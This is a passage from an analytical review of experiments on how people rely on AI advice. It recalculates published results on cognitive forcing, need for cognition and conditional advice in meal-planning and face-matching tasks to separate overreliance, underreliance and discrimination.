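Reliance loss measures the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Researchers calculate it by comparing the benchmark with the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. Someone who follows the AI in only 40 cases would do best if all 40 came from the group where the AI is strong, which would give her 40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.7 = 64 correct answers. That is 12 below the benchmark, so her reliance loss is 12/16, or 0.75.

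Discrimination loss is how much a person's score drops because she follows the AI in the wrong cases. It is the difference between the best possible score at her reliance level and her actual score, again divided by 16.

When the total loss is split this way, a forcing function that lowers reliance should affect reliance loss, and one that improves judgment should reduce discrimination loss. But discrimination loss can also fall when nobody's judgment improves, so a fall doesn't prove that the forcing function helped people judge the advice. The table shows the results for people who follow the AI at random.

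| Share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI | Average score | Best possible score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 56 | 68 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 52 | 76 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 48 | 64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 2.25 | 0 |

A person who follows the AI at random 60% of the time scores 52 and has a discrimination loss of 1.5. If a forcing function makes her follow it at random 40% of the time, her score drops to 48, but her discrimination loss falls to 1.0 even though she still isn't telling good advice from bad. The loss falls because it depends on how much a perfect judge could achieve at the same reliance level. At 0% or 100% reliance, no one can choose which advice to follow, so everyone has a discrimination loss of zero.

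The framework would still show that this forcing function makes decisions worse, because the total loss rises from 1.5 to 1.75. But discrimination loss alone should not be read as a measure of ability. A fairer measure is where a person's score falls between the score from random following and the best possible score at the same reliance level. Suppose someone scores 64 at a reliance level of 60%, halfway between the random score of 52 and the best possible score of 76. If she drops to a level of 40% and scores 56, she is still halfway, now between 48 and 64. Her judgment has not changed on this scale, although her discrimination loss has fallen from 0.75 to 0.5.

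### What the decomposition found in three experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, one of which tested a forcing function.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the people that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Hardly any interface could have helped people do better than the AI alone, and none did. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting parts of the text, but a similar reliance loss.

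Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had not helped further because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In a setting like this, a forcing function that only reduced reliance could recover very little of it.

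Fogliato and colleagues (2021) tested a form of forcing in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that answering first can bring reliance closer to the right level without necessarily helping people see when the AI is likely to do better than they are.

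That conclusion is reasonable, but the slight rise in discrimination loss does not show that answering first made people's judgment worse. The table above shows a stronger version of the same pattern when a person goes from following the AI at random 80% of the time to 60%. Her reliance loss disappears and her discrimination loss doubles, although her judgment is no worse. The reanalysis therefore gives no sign that answering first improved discrimination, and little reason to think it did harm.

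The benchmark is also difficult to estimate. Researchers need to know how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but when every hotel review or defendant is different, each kind contains only one case. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed outcomes as if a rational person could have foreseen them. In the example of 100 disagreements, this would raise the benchmark from 76 to 100, because one of the two answers is always right. It also counts failures to predict the unpredictable as people's mistakes, which is the problem Fok and Weld identified. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

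### The evidence behind a positive rating

Raees and Papangelis also looked at whether interventions improved appropriate reliance. They counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. They rated the effect of cognitive forcing as positive.

This rating cites only the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The review's list of measures includes that experiment under overreliance but not under underreliance, RAIR or RSR. Schemmer and colleagues also note in a footnote that Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance in the same way but did not consider underreliance. The review lists the experiment among those that measured the effect of AI advice on accuracy, but describes this as a comparison between having advice and having none.

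So the rating is based on a study that, according to the review itself, did not measure how often people rejected correct advice. The radiologist's prompt would have received the same rating. The forcing functions in that experiment may still have helped people tell good advice from bad, even though the study didn't measure this.

The review's positive rating for making people put in more effort has the same weakness, because the review lists the study behind it under overreliance but not underreliance. The rating for second opinions is better supported. It cites two studies that measured both kinds of error, one of them by Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), *Does More Advice Help?*. That paper's survey of earlier work gives cognitive forcing as an example of an intervention that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. The review and this paper therefore describe cognitive forcing quite differently,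 depending on whether they count the correct advice that people reject.

Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have concentrated on overreliance and somewhat overlooked underreliance. They also point out that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Their selection is also narrow, and omits a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues on forcing through partial explanations, even though they cite it.

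### What an experiment has to record

To find out what a forcing function does, researchers need four things for every decision: the AI's advice, whether it was right, the person's final answer, and the answer the person would have given alone. They can get the last by having participants in every group answer before seeing the advice or, if answering first is the step being tested, by adding a separate group that gets no advice. They should report results separately for right and wrong advice, for each person as well as each group, so that others can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

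The number of decisions matters too, and people usually see few wrong recommendations. If each person sees three, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an individual's overreliance rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Someone who accepts half of all wrong advice in the long run can never score 1/2, and has a one in four chance of scoring 0 or 1. Such a rate provides little evidence about which people a forcing function helps.

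Measures that use only disagreements are based on even fewer cases. Schemmer and colleagues gave each person eight wrong recommendations, but RSR counts only those where the person's first answer was right. People were right about 55% of the time, so if they did equally well on these reviews, each person's RSR rested on about four decisions.

Averaging over many people makes the group's rate more precise, but the harm from forcing can still be harder to detect than the benefit. In the example of Interfaces A, B and C, forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 59 decisions on wrong advice in each group. A fall in acceptance of right advice from 90% to 83.75% would cancel this benefit, but researchers need about 454 decisions on right advice in each group to have the same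 chance of detecting it.

With 59 wrong recommendations and four times as many right ones, the experiment would probably find the benefit but would miss the harm about half the time. A report that forcing reduced overreliance "with no significant effect on underreliance" could therefore describe an interface that had no overall benefit. These figures assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so real experiments need more decisions. If each person made ten decisions with a correlation of 0.2 between them, researchers would need 2.8 times as many in total.

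Researchers can collect more decisions on wrong advice by showing people wrong advice more often. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but chose reviews so that it was right on only half of those people saw. This makes the estimate of RSR more precise but changes the problem people face. A forcing function that only lowers reliance can then, like Interface B, raise accuracy in the experiment but lower it when people use the same AI at work.

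## The first experiment, from 2021, and what its numbers imply

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice, and later papers often cite it as evidence that forcing works. The 2021 paper reports people's accuracy when the AI was wrong and their accuracy over all the questions. It does not report their accuracy when the AI was right, but this can be calculated from the other two figures.

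### The task and the six conditions

For each photograph in the meal task, participants chose an ingredient to remove and another to replace it, each from a list of about ten options. They were supposed to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and this choice had a clear right answer because each plate held one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest. The replacement was supposed to be low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Buçinca and colleagues ranked the possible replacements by a formula that combined carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity, and counted only the top one as correct. Someone who guessed would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

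Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrate, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The interface listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, so someone who compared the list with the photograph could notice that an ingredient such as rice was missing.

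One condition had no AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each of four replacements. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but only after people had answered, waited or clicked a button.

The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate, and another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. The remaining 199 had each worked with two randomly chosen designs, in blocks of 13 questions. The first question in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong advice.

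### What Buçinca and colleagues found

The first choice, which ingredient to remove, is the clearest test of whether people followed the AI. The table pools the two explanation designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another, as the paper does.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
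| Accepted the AI's wrong choice (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

These are adjusted means, which allow for the fact that each person used two of the designs.

When the AI was wrong, people who used a forcing design answered correctly more than three times as often as people who only saw explanations, and they accepted the AI's mistake less often. Both differences were statistically significant. But people without AI did much better than either group on the same questions, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

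Over all the questions, people with forcing and people with explanations did about equally well, and both groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Results were similar for the full decision, which counted as right only if both choices were correct. People with explanations got 35% of full decisions right, people with forcing 33%, and people without the AI 17%. When the AI was wrong, these figures were 3%, 9% and 18%. Overreliance on the full decision fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant, so the finding that forcing reduces overreliance is based on the first choice.

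Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve accuracy when the AI was wrong, and therefore overall. Their results supported the first prediction but not the second. The second follows from the first only if forcing doesn't reduce accuracy when the AI is right. One question in four came with wrong advice, so without such a loss, a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions would have raised overall accuracy from 56% to about 61%, but it rose only to 57%.

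### Accuracy when the AI was right

A quarter of each overall score comes from questions with wrong advice and three quarters from questions with right advice. This gives:

accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

For the explanation designs, this is (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the forcing designs and 0.40 for people without the AI.

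| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong (published) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

In a block of 12 questions, someone using a forcing design got 0.57 more answers right on the three questions with wrong advice and 0.45 fewer on the nine with right advice, so the gain and loss nearly cancel. For the full decision, accuracy when the AI was right comes to 46% with explanations and 41% with forcing, again a loss of about five points. The experiment also measured how much carbohydrate people's swaps saved and how well the flavours matched, and the same arithmetic gives a small loss on both when the advice was right.

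If people's accuracy stayed the same both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, forcing would have no net effect on overall accuracy with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points. People might behave differently with a better AI, particularly if they noticed it was better.

The calculated figures also show that people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone only because they didn't follow some of its right advice. Buçinca and colleagues observe this shortfall and suggest that overreliance was part of the reason, but accepting wrong advice cannot put anyone behind the AI, because the AI gets those questions wrong too. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. People with explanations gained about 2 points on this score by correcting the AI's mistakes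 and lost 21 by giving wrong answers where it was right, which left them at 56%. People with forcing gained about 7 points and lost about 25, so forcing did not reduce the loss from rejecting right advice.

### Better discrimination or lower reliance?

When the AI is right, a correct answer is the same as the AI's answer, so accuracy on those questions can serve as the share of right advice that people accepted. The published overreliance figures serve as the share of wrong advice they accepted. The values below for discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c) are calculated from these two shares.

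| Design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Forcing | 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 |

Both measures were higher for people who used the forcing designs. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and less willing to accept either. Even so, a d′ of 0.49 is poor, less than half that of the hypothetical users of Interface A.

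With forcing, people accepted 48% of the wrong advice and about 67% of the right advice. If forcing had only raised their threshold for accepting advice and left d′ at 0.22, they would have accepted about 57% of the right advice.

The comparison with ignoring advice at random leads to the same figure by another route. People with explanations were right 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, and people without the AI were right 49% of the time. To reach the 27% that people achieved with forcing, users of the explanation designs would have had to ignore the AI on about 46% of questions and answer those on their own:

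0.54 × 0.08 + 0.46 × 0.49 = 0.27

Their accuracy when the AI was right would then have been:

0.54 × 0.72 + 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.57

So when the AI's advice was right, forcing left accuracy about ten points higher than ignoring the AI at random would have. The overall scores show the same thing without relying on the calculated figures. Overall accuracy stayed at about 56%, whereas ignoring the AI at random on 46% of questions would have lowered it to about 50%, because people did much worse without the AI.

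People's own knowledge of the task cannot account for the rise in d′ to 0.49 either. If people had ignored advice at random in a way that reproduced both published results for wrong advice (27% correct and 48% overreliance), d′ would have been 0.23, almost exactly its value with the explanation designs.

The results for the full decision are less clear. Forcing again does better than ignoring the AI at random, which would have left people 34% accurate when the AI was right, compared with the 41% calculated from the published scores. But d′ is 0.42 both with explanations and with forcing, and only c rises, from 0.32 to 0.44. On this measure alone, forcing seems to change only the threshold.

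The full decision is a worse measure of acceptance, though, because the AI offered four replacements. A person could remove the ingredient it named, pick the second replacement on its list, and count as having disagreed. This seems to have happened a lot. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people shown explanations removed it 64% of the time but made the whole recommended swap only 30% of the time. The choice of which ingredient to remove is closer to a simple yes or no. For that choice, the best estimate is that forcing improved discrimination somewhat and also made people less willing to accept advice.

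### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

All of these estimates are calculated from published means, not individual answers, and nobody has tested them for significance. Because the means are rounded to two decimal places, the fall in accuracy when the AI's advice was right could be anywhere from about three to seven percentage points, even before allowing for chance.

The paper's standard errors allow only a rough estimate of the role of chance, because the means are not independent. Many people contributed to more than one mean, and the questions with wrong advice also count towards the overall score. If the means are treated as independent, the five-point fall on right advice has a standard error of about four points, and so does the ten-point advantage over random ignoring. On that basis, the evidence that forcing did more than make people ignore the AI is reasonably good, but the evidence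 that it made them answer fewer questions correctly when the advice was right is weak. A proper test would need each person's answers.

The arithmetic also counts all agreement with the AI as acceptance of its advice, but some people may have reached the same answer on their own. On the questions where the AI was right, people without it found the right ingredient 40% of the time. Only the design in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice recorded their initial answers, and the published results do not use them.

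The questions may not have been equally hard either. Without the AI, people were right on 49% of the questions where its advice was wrong and on 40% of the others, so the AI's mistakes were on meals that people found slightly easier. Anyone could also spot those mistakes by looking at the plate. There is no such visible sign when a program wrongly predicts whether a borrower will repay, so forcing might do less there to help people tell good advice from bad.

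Pooling the designs can hide differences between them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs or between the two explanation designs. But the five designs together produced only 663 decisions on wrong advice, from about 44 people per design making three decisions each. With samples this small, the study could have missed a large difference. One forcing design may have helped people tell good advice from bad while another only kept them from seeing the advice, and the pooled average would mix the two effects.

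Finally, every AI design in the comparison included explanations, so the experiment can't show how forcing compares with a recommendation alone. Some of the studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite suggest that explanations make people accept more advice, whether good or bad. If so, part of the difference could come from the effect of seeing explanations immediately.

### Conflicting accounts of the result

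Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve overall performance. Together, these findings suggest that people in the forcing conditions did worse when the AI's advice was right, but Buçinca and colleagues do not say this. They attribute people's failure to match the AI's performance to the overreliance that remained, and they treat the drawback of forcing as one of usability. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the explanation designs. They also rated them lower on trust and preference, but not significantly.

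Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues describe the same experiment differently in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They write that cognitive forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions, "yielding no significant differences when humans are not aided by an AI".

The first part of this summary goes beyond the 2021 paper, which never compares the groups on right advice alone. It does agree with the calculated fall from 72% to 67%, but that fall is small and could be due to chance. The second part is hard to interpret. If it means that people with forcing did no better than people without the AI, the published results contradict it. Over all questions, people with forcing scored 57% against 42% for the ingredient and 33% against 17% for the full decision, and both differences were significant. When the AI was wrong, people without the AI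 did significantly better. Vasconcelos and colleagues may have meant that forcing and explanations did not differ overall, which is correct.

The two papers also disagree about why forcing works. Buçinca and colleagues say it makes people think about the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people decide whether to rely on the AI by weighing effort against reward, and suggest that forcing makes relying on it take more effort. That extra effort would put people off right advice as much as wrong advice, since they make it before they know which they will get. This account alone therefore predicts that people rely less on the AI, but doesn't explain why they get better at telling right advice from wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest elsewhere that forcing may work by making the task harder, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that people overrely more on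 an AI's predictions when a task is harder.

The correlations in the 2021 paper offer a little support to each side. People who found the task more difficult chose the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong and less often when it was right, as we would expect if they relied on it less. But people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its wrong advice and not significantly more of its right advice. If trust only affected how willing people were to accept advice in general, it should have affected both. These correlations can't show what the forcing designs caused, but they do show that the researchers had the data on right advice and could have compared the groups directly.

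Some later summaries make the result sound better than it was. Ghosh and colleagues write that stricter forcing improved the quality of decisions at the cost of usability, but it improved only decisions where the AI was wrong. They also say the experiment required people to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the three designs did. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that forcing was better at reducing overreliance than explanations "or the baseline condition". The baseline had no AI to overrely on, and people in it did better than people with forcing on the questions the AI got wrong. A news article, Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, is more careful and limits the improvement to cases where the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, but it doesn't mention that the improvement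 disappeared in the overall result.

### Results by need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also asked who benefits from forcing. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median into a high group and a low group. The last three rows of the table use the same arithmetic as before.

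| Choosing the ingredient to remove | High: explanations | High: forcing | Low: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Correct over all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| d′ (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
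| c (calculated) | −0.89 | −0.53 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

When the AI was wrong, both groups chose the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing. On those questions, the high group also got the full decision right significantly more often, rising from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Overreliance also fell significantly only in the high group. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and warn that it could widen the gap between those people and everyone else.

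The calculated values of d′ also rise more in the high group. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the full decision, the high group's improvement exceeds the low group's by six points, with a standard error of about four if the means are treated as independent. On the choice of ingredient, the improvements were nearly the same, at 21 and 17 points. Over all the questions, neither group gained significantly, and the low group's score for the full decision fell from 25% to 21%, though this could easily be chance.

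One result in the table doesn't fit the theory behind forcing well. If people overrely on AI because they avoid mental effort, those who dislike effort should overrely most. When the advice came with explanations, the people who enjoyed thinking accepted 77% of the wrong advice and the others accepted 50%. But the others also accepted much less of the right advice, and when the AI was wrong they were more than twice as likely to give a wrong answer of their own (38% against 16%), so their lower overreliance is not a sign of good judgment. Perhaps some of them paid little attention to the AI, or to the task.

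The paper doesn't give separate results without the AI for each group, so we can't compare either group with random ignoring. The high group probably knew more about the task, and its higher d′ with forcing could partly reflect that knowledge. These people may also have become warier in general, since their average trust in the AI was significantly lower with forcing (3.56 out of 5) than with explanations (3.89). The low group's average trust was 3.93 with both.

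Other studies have since reported a similar split. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) says that he and his colleagues found comparable effects of need for cognition in their own forcing experiment. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

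Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues later trained a system to choose what kind of AI support to offer for each decision, taking into account the person's need for cognition and how certain the AI was. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, in which participants prescribed exercise. A version of the system trained to maximise accuracy led to better decisions than the baselines, both for people with a high need for cognition and for those with a low one.

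While examining what the system had learned, the researchers noticed that people low in need for cognition were unlikely to ask for advice when they had to request it. For these people, advice on request is close to having no AI at all. One of the three forcing designs in the 2021 experiment gave advice only on request, so some of the lower reliance in the experiment's pooled results may have come from people who never asked for it.

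## Deciding first, waiting, and asking for advice: effects on right and wrong advice

The 2021 experiment could not isolate the effect of advice on request. Kokje and colleagues tested it separately in the first of three preregistered experiments on face matching. Participants decided whether two photographs of male faces showed the same person, which was true of half the pairs. The AI was a real face-recognition program that judged 92.5% of pairs correctly. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many, and the top 10% of participants earned a bonus.

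Some of these designs hide the AI's answer, so Kokje and colleagues distinguish the AI's prediction, which exists for every pair, from its advice, which is a prediction the participant saw.

### Advice on request

In experiment 1a, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs the advice appeared with the faces, and for the other half people had to press a key to see it. They pressed it for only 26.5% of those pairs.

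The results are odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the odds of a correct answer were lower with advice on request than with concurrent advice.

| AI's prediction | Odds ratio for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Right | 0.87 (p = 0.049) |
| Wrong | 1.40 (calculated; not significant) |
| All pairs | 0.93 (p = 0.255) |

Odds ratios can separate discrimination from the acceptance threshold, much as d′ and c do. A person who agrees less with the AI gives fewer correct answers when it is right and more when it is wrong, so dividing the ratio for wrong predictions by the ratio for right ones measures how far the threshold moved. The result, 1.61, is the interaction that Kokje and colleagues tested and found significant (p = 0.014). A person who discriminates better gives more correct answers in both cases, so multiplying the two ratios measures the change in discrimination. The product is 1.22, an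 improvement, but only about one standard error from no change if the two effects are independent. So there is good evidence that people agreed with the AI less when they had to ask for its advice, but little evidence that they discriminated better.

The regression also gives estimates for an average participant judging an average pair, from which d′ and c follow.

| Design | Agreed with right prediction | Agreed with wrong prediction | d′ | c |
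|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent advice | 95.6% | 29.6% | 2.24 | −0.58 |
| Advice on request | 94.9% | 23.1% | 2.37 | −0.45 |

When people saw advice only on request, their agreement with the AI fell by less than one percentage point when its prediction was right and by more than six when it was wrong. But because right predictions were twelve times as common as wrong ones, people would lose about six correct answers and gain about five in every 1,000 pairs.

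On the pairs where people asked for advice, they agreed with the AI more than people did with concurrent advice, mainly when it was right. On the pairs where they didn't ask, they agreed with it less. But people chose when to ask, and Kokje and colleagues think they asked when they were undecided, which is when anyone would be easiest to persuade. So these differences don't show that asking makes people more likely to follow the advice. Only the comparison between the whole conditions avoids this problem.

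In experiment 1b, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible, and people could request a similarity rating, a percentage showing how alike the AI rated the two faces. They requested it on 12.0% of pairs when the advice was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. If we treat a request as a sign of suspicion, people were somewhat more suspicious of the wrong advice, with a d′ of about 0.33.

This suspicion did not lead to better decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between ratings on request and ratings that always appeared, whether the advice was right or wrong. On pairs with right advice, the odds of a correct answer were 0.70 times as high when people asked for the rating as when it always appeared. On pairs with wrong advice, average accuracy was highest when people asked, but not significantly so. The odds ratio for those pairs was about 0.92 in a regression that adjusted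 for differences between pairs and between people, which gives no sign of a benefit.

People again chose the pairs on which they asked for similarity ratings, and probably chose those where they already doubted the advice, so Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that the ratings were detrimental is too strong. Explanations on request had the opposite effect in an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt (2024), which they cite. People relied on the AI more, rejecting right advice less often, but they did not accept wrong advice any less often. What people do after asking may depend on what they can ask for, because people ask for an answer when they are undecided and for more information when they distrust the answer they have.

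### Advice only after a disagreement

In experiment 2, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with conditional advice. In the conditional design, they answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it differed from their answer, in which case they had to answer again. They knew this rule, and the instructions explained that a disagreement didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

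People answered 93.17% of pairs correctly with conditional advice. The published error rates imply 92.3% with concurrent advice, and the difference was not significant. Both kinds of advice were significantly better than none. The conditional design also outperformed the AI alone by only 23 decisions out of 3,440.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of decisions behind them.

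| Decisions | Concurrent advice | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (3,182 per design)** | | |
| First answer agreed, so no advice appeared | – | 2,844 |
| Accepted the advice | 2,990 | 200 |
| Rejected the advice | 192 | 138 |
| **AI wrong (258 per design)** | | |
| First answer agreed, so no advice appeared | – | 66 |
| Accepted the advice | 73 | 31 |
| Rejected the advice | 185 | 161 |

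Kokje and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all 3,440 decisions. Overreliance falls from 2.12% (73 decisions) to 0.90% (31), and underreliance from 5.58% (192) to 4.01% (138). Both reductions are significant, so conditional advice seems to lower both kinds of error.

But the 31 cases of overreliance leave out 66 in which a person's first answer matched the AI's mistake. Nobody relied on the AI in these cases, because no advice appeared, but the final answer was still wrong, and a traveller with somebody else's passport would have got through. These cases are another 1.92% of the total, and adding them brings final agreement with wrong predictions to 2.82%, compared with 2.12% for concurrent advice. Kokje and colleagues also report the 2.82% figure.

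### How the denominator changes the result

The same decisions give very different values of d′ and c depending on which ones we count.

| What is counted | Agreed with right | Agreed with wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent advice | 94.0% | 28.3% | 2.13 | −0.49 |
| Conditional: only advice that people saw | 59.2% | 16.1% | 1.22 | 0.38 |
| Conditional: all predictions, leaving out the 66 shared errors from agreement with wrong ones | 95.7% | 12.0% | 2.89 | −0.27 |
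| Conditional: all predictions, final answers | 95.7% | 37.6% | 2.03 | −0.70 |
| Conditional: first answers, before any advice | 89.4% | 25.6% | 1.90 | −0.30 |

In their final answers, which decide who gets through the border, people agreed with the AI more often than those given concurrent advice did, whether it was right or wrong, and they were about as good at telling right advice from wrong. Counting only the advice they saw makes them seem much more reluctant to accept any of it. Leaving out the errors they shared with the AI makes them seem dramatically better at telling right advice from wrong.

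The regression supports this last reading. With conditional advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.48 times as high when the AI was right and about 0.53 times as high when it was wrong, and both differences were significant. Dividing and multiplying these ratios as before shows a clear shift towards agreeing with the AI and no detectable change in how well people told good advice from bad. Advice on request had the opposite result.

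The rule for showing advice explains part of the shift. There are only two possible answers, and the advice appears only when the person's answer differs from the AI's, so anyone who changes their answer adopts the AI's. That change corrects an error if the AI is right and introduces one if it is wrong.

Kokje and colleagues point out that if the shared errors are excluded, people do better on wrong predictions with conditional advice (161 of 192 right, or 84%) than with concurrent advice (72%). But the conditional-advice figure then leaves out the pairs that fooled people, while the concurrent-advice figure still includes equivalent pairs, many of which presumably fooled the same participants too.

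Because agreement with the AI rose with conditional advice, we compare the result with copying the AI at random instead of ignoring it at random. If people with concurrent advice had copied the AI on a random 13% of pairs, their accuracy when the AI was wrong would have fallen to 62.4%, the same as with conditional advice. Their accuracy when the AI was right would have risen to 94.7%, compared with 95.7% with conditional advice. So people with conditional advice did slightly better than people with concurrent advice would have done by copying the AI more often at random, even though d′ did not rise.

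### Does less overreliance cost more underreliance?

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. Experiment 1a is consistent with this, although the improvement on wrong predictions was not significant. Experiment 2 does not fit the conclusion, because overreliance and underreliance both fell in their overall percentages, while the final answers contained fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong.

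Their conclusion makes more sense if we look only at the advice people saw. People accepted right advice 94% of the time when it came with the faces and 59% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. But the 94% includes every easy pair on which people would have agreed with the AI anyway, while the 59% includes only pairs on which they had already disagreed with it.

People's first answers allow a fairer comparison. Without advice, people agreed with 2,844 of the 3,182 right predictions, leaving 338 where advice could have changed their minds. With concurrent advice they agreed with 2,990, an increase of 146, or 43% of those 338. With conditional advice the increase was 200, or 59%. For wrong predictions, agreement rose by 7 of a possible 192 (4%) with concurrent advice and by 31 (16%) with conditional advice. This calculation assumes that seeing the advice never made people disagree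 with a prediction they would have agreed with on their own, so the true figures for concurrent advice could be higher. Even so, the results don't support the idea that people who had already answered were harder to persuade.

People's answers matched 25.6% of wrong predictions before they saw any advice and 28.3% with concurrent advice, so there was little anchoring to prevent. Most of the apparent overreliance in the concurrent condition was probably mistakes people would have made without advice.

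People with conditional advice did reject too much right advice, but for a different reason. The AI was right about 92.5% of all pairs, but in only 338 of the 530 disagreements (64%), because people and the AI usually agreed on the easy pairs. People switched to the AI's answer in 44% of disagreements and ended up right in 68%. Switching equally often at random would have made them right in 48%, and always switching in 64%, so they could tell better than chance when the AI was right.

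Participants' threshold for accepting contradicting advice was too high, though. With a d′ of 1.22 and an AI that is right in 64% of disagreements, the best value of c is about −0.46, and theirs was 0.38. With the same discrimination and the best threshold, they would have got about 36 more pairs right, raising overall accuracy to 94.2%. Berger and colleagues also found low acceptance of contradicting advice, across ten datasets. Participants' confidence ratings fit this pattern. Compared with when they made errors, they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but no more confident when they accepted right advice.

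Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism is more useful. That may be true of advice on request, but 97 of the AI's mistakes got through under the conditional design, compared with 73 under concurrent advice. Showing people that the AI agreed with them would probably not have helped with the 66 errors they shared with it, since it would only have confirmed their answer.

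A system can also show advice based on its likely accuracy, instead of on disagreement. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predict the outcome of a defendant's case, and a trained policy then decides whether to show them an algorithm's risk assessment. The researchers trained the policy to show the assessment only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's own prediction, which was true of about a third of the predictions in their data. The policy therefore filters out some bad advice before people see it. But it would not catch errors that the person and the algorithm share either, because the algorithm's assessment is then no better than the person's prediction.

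### Radiologists who could leave their first answer alone

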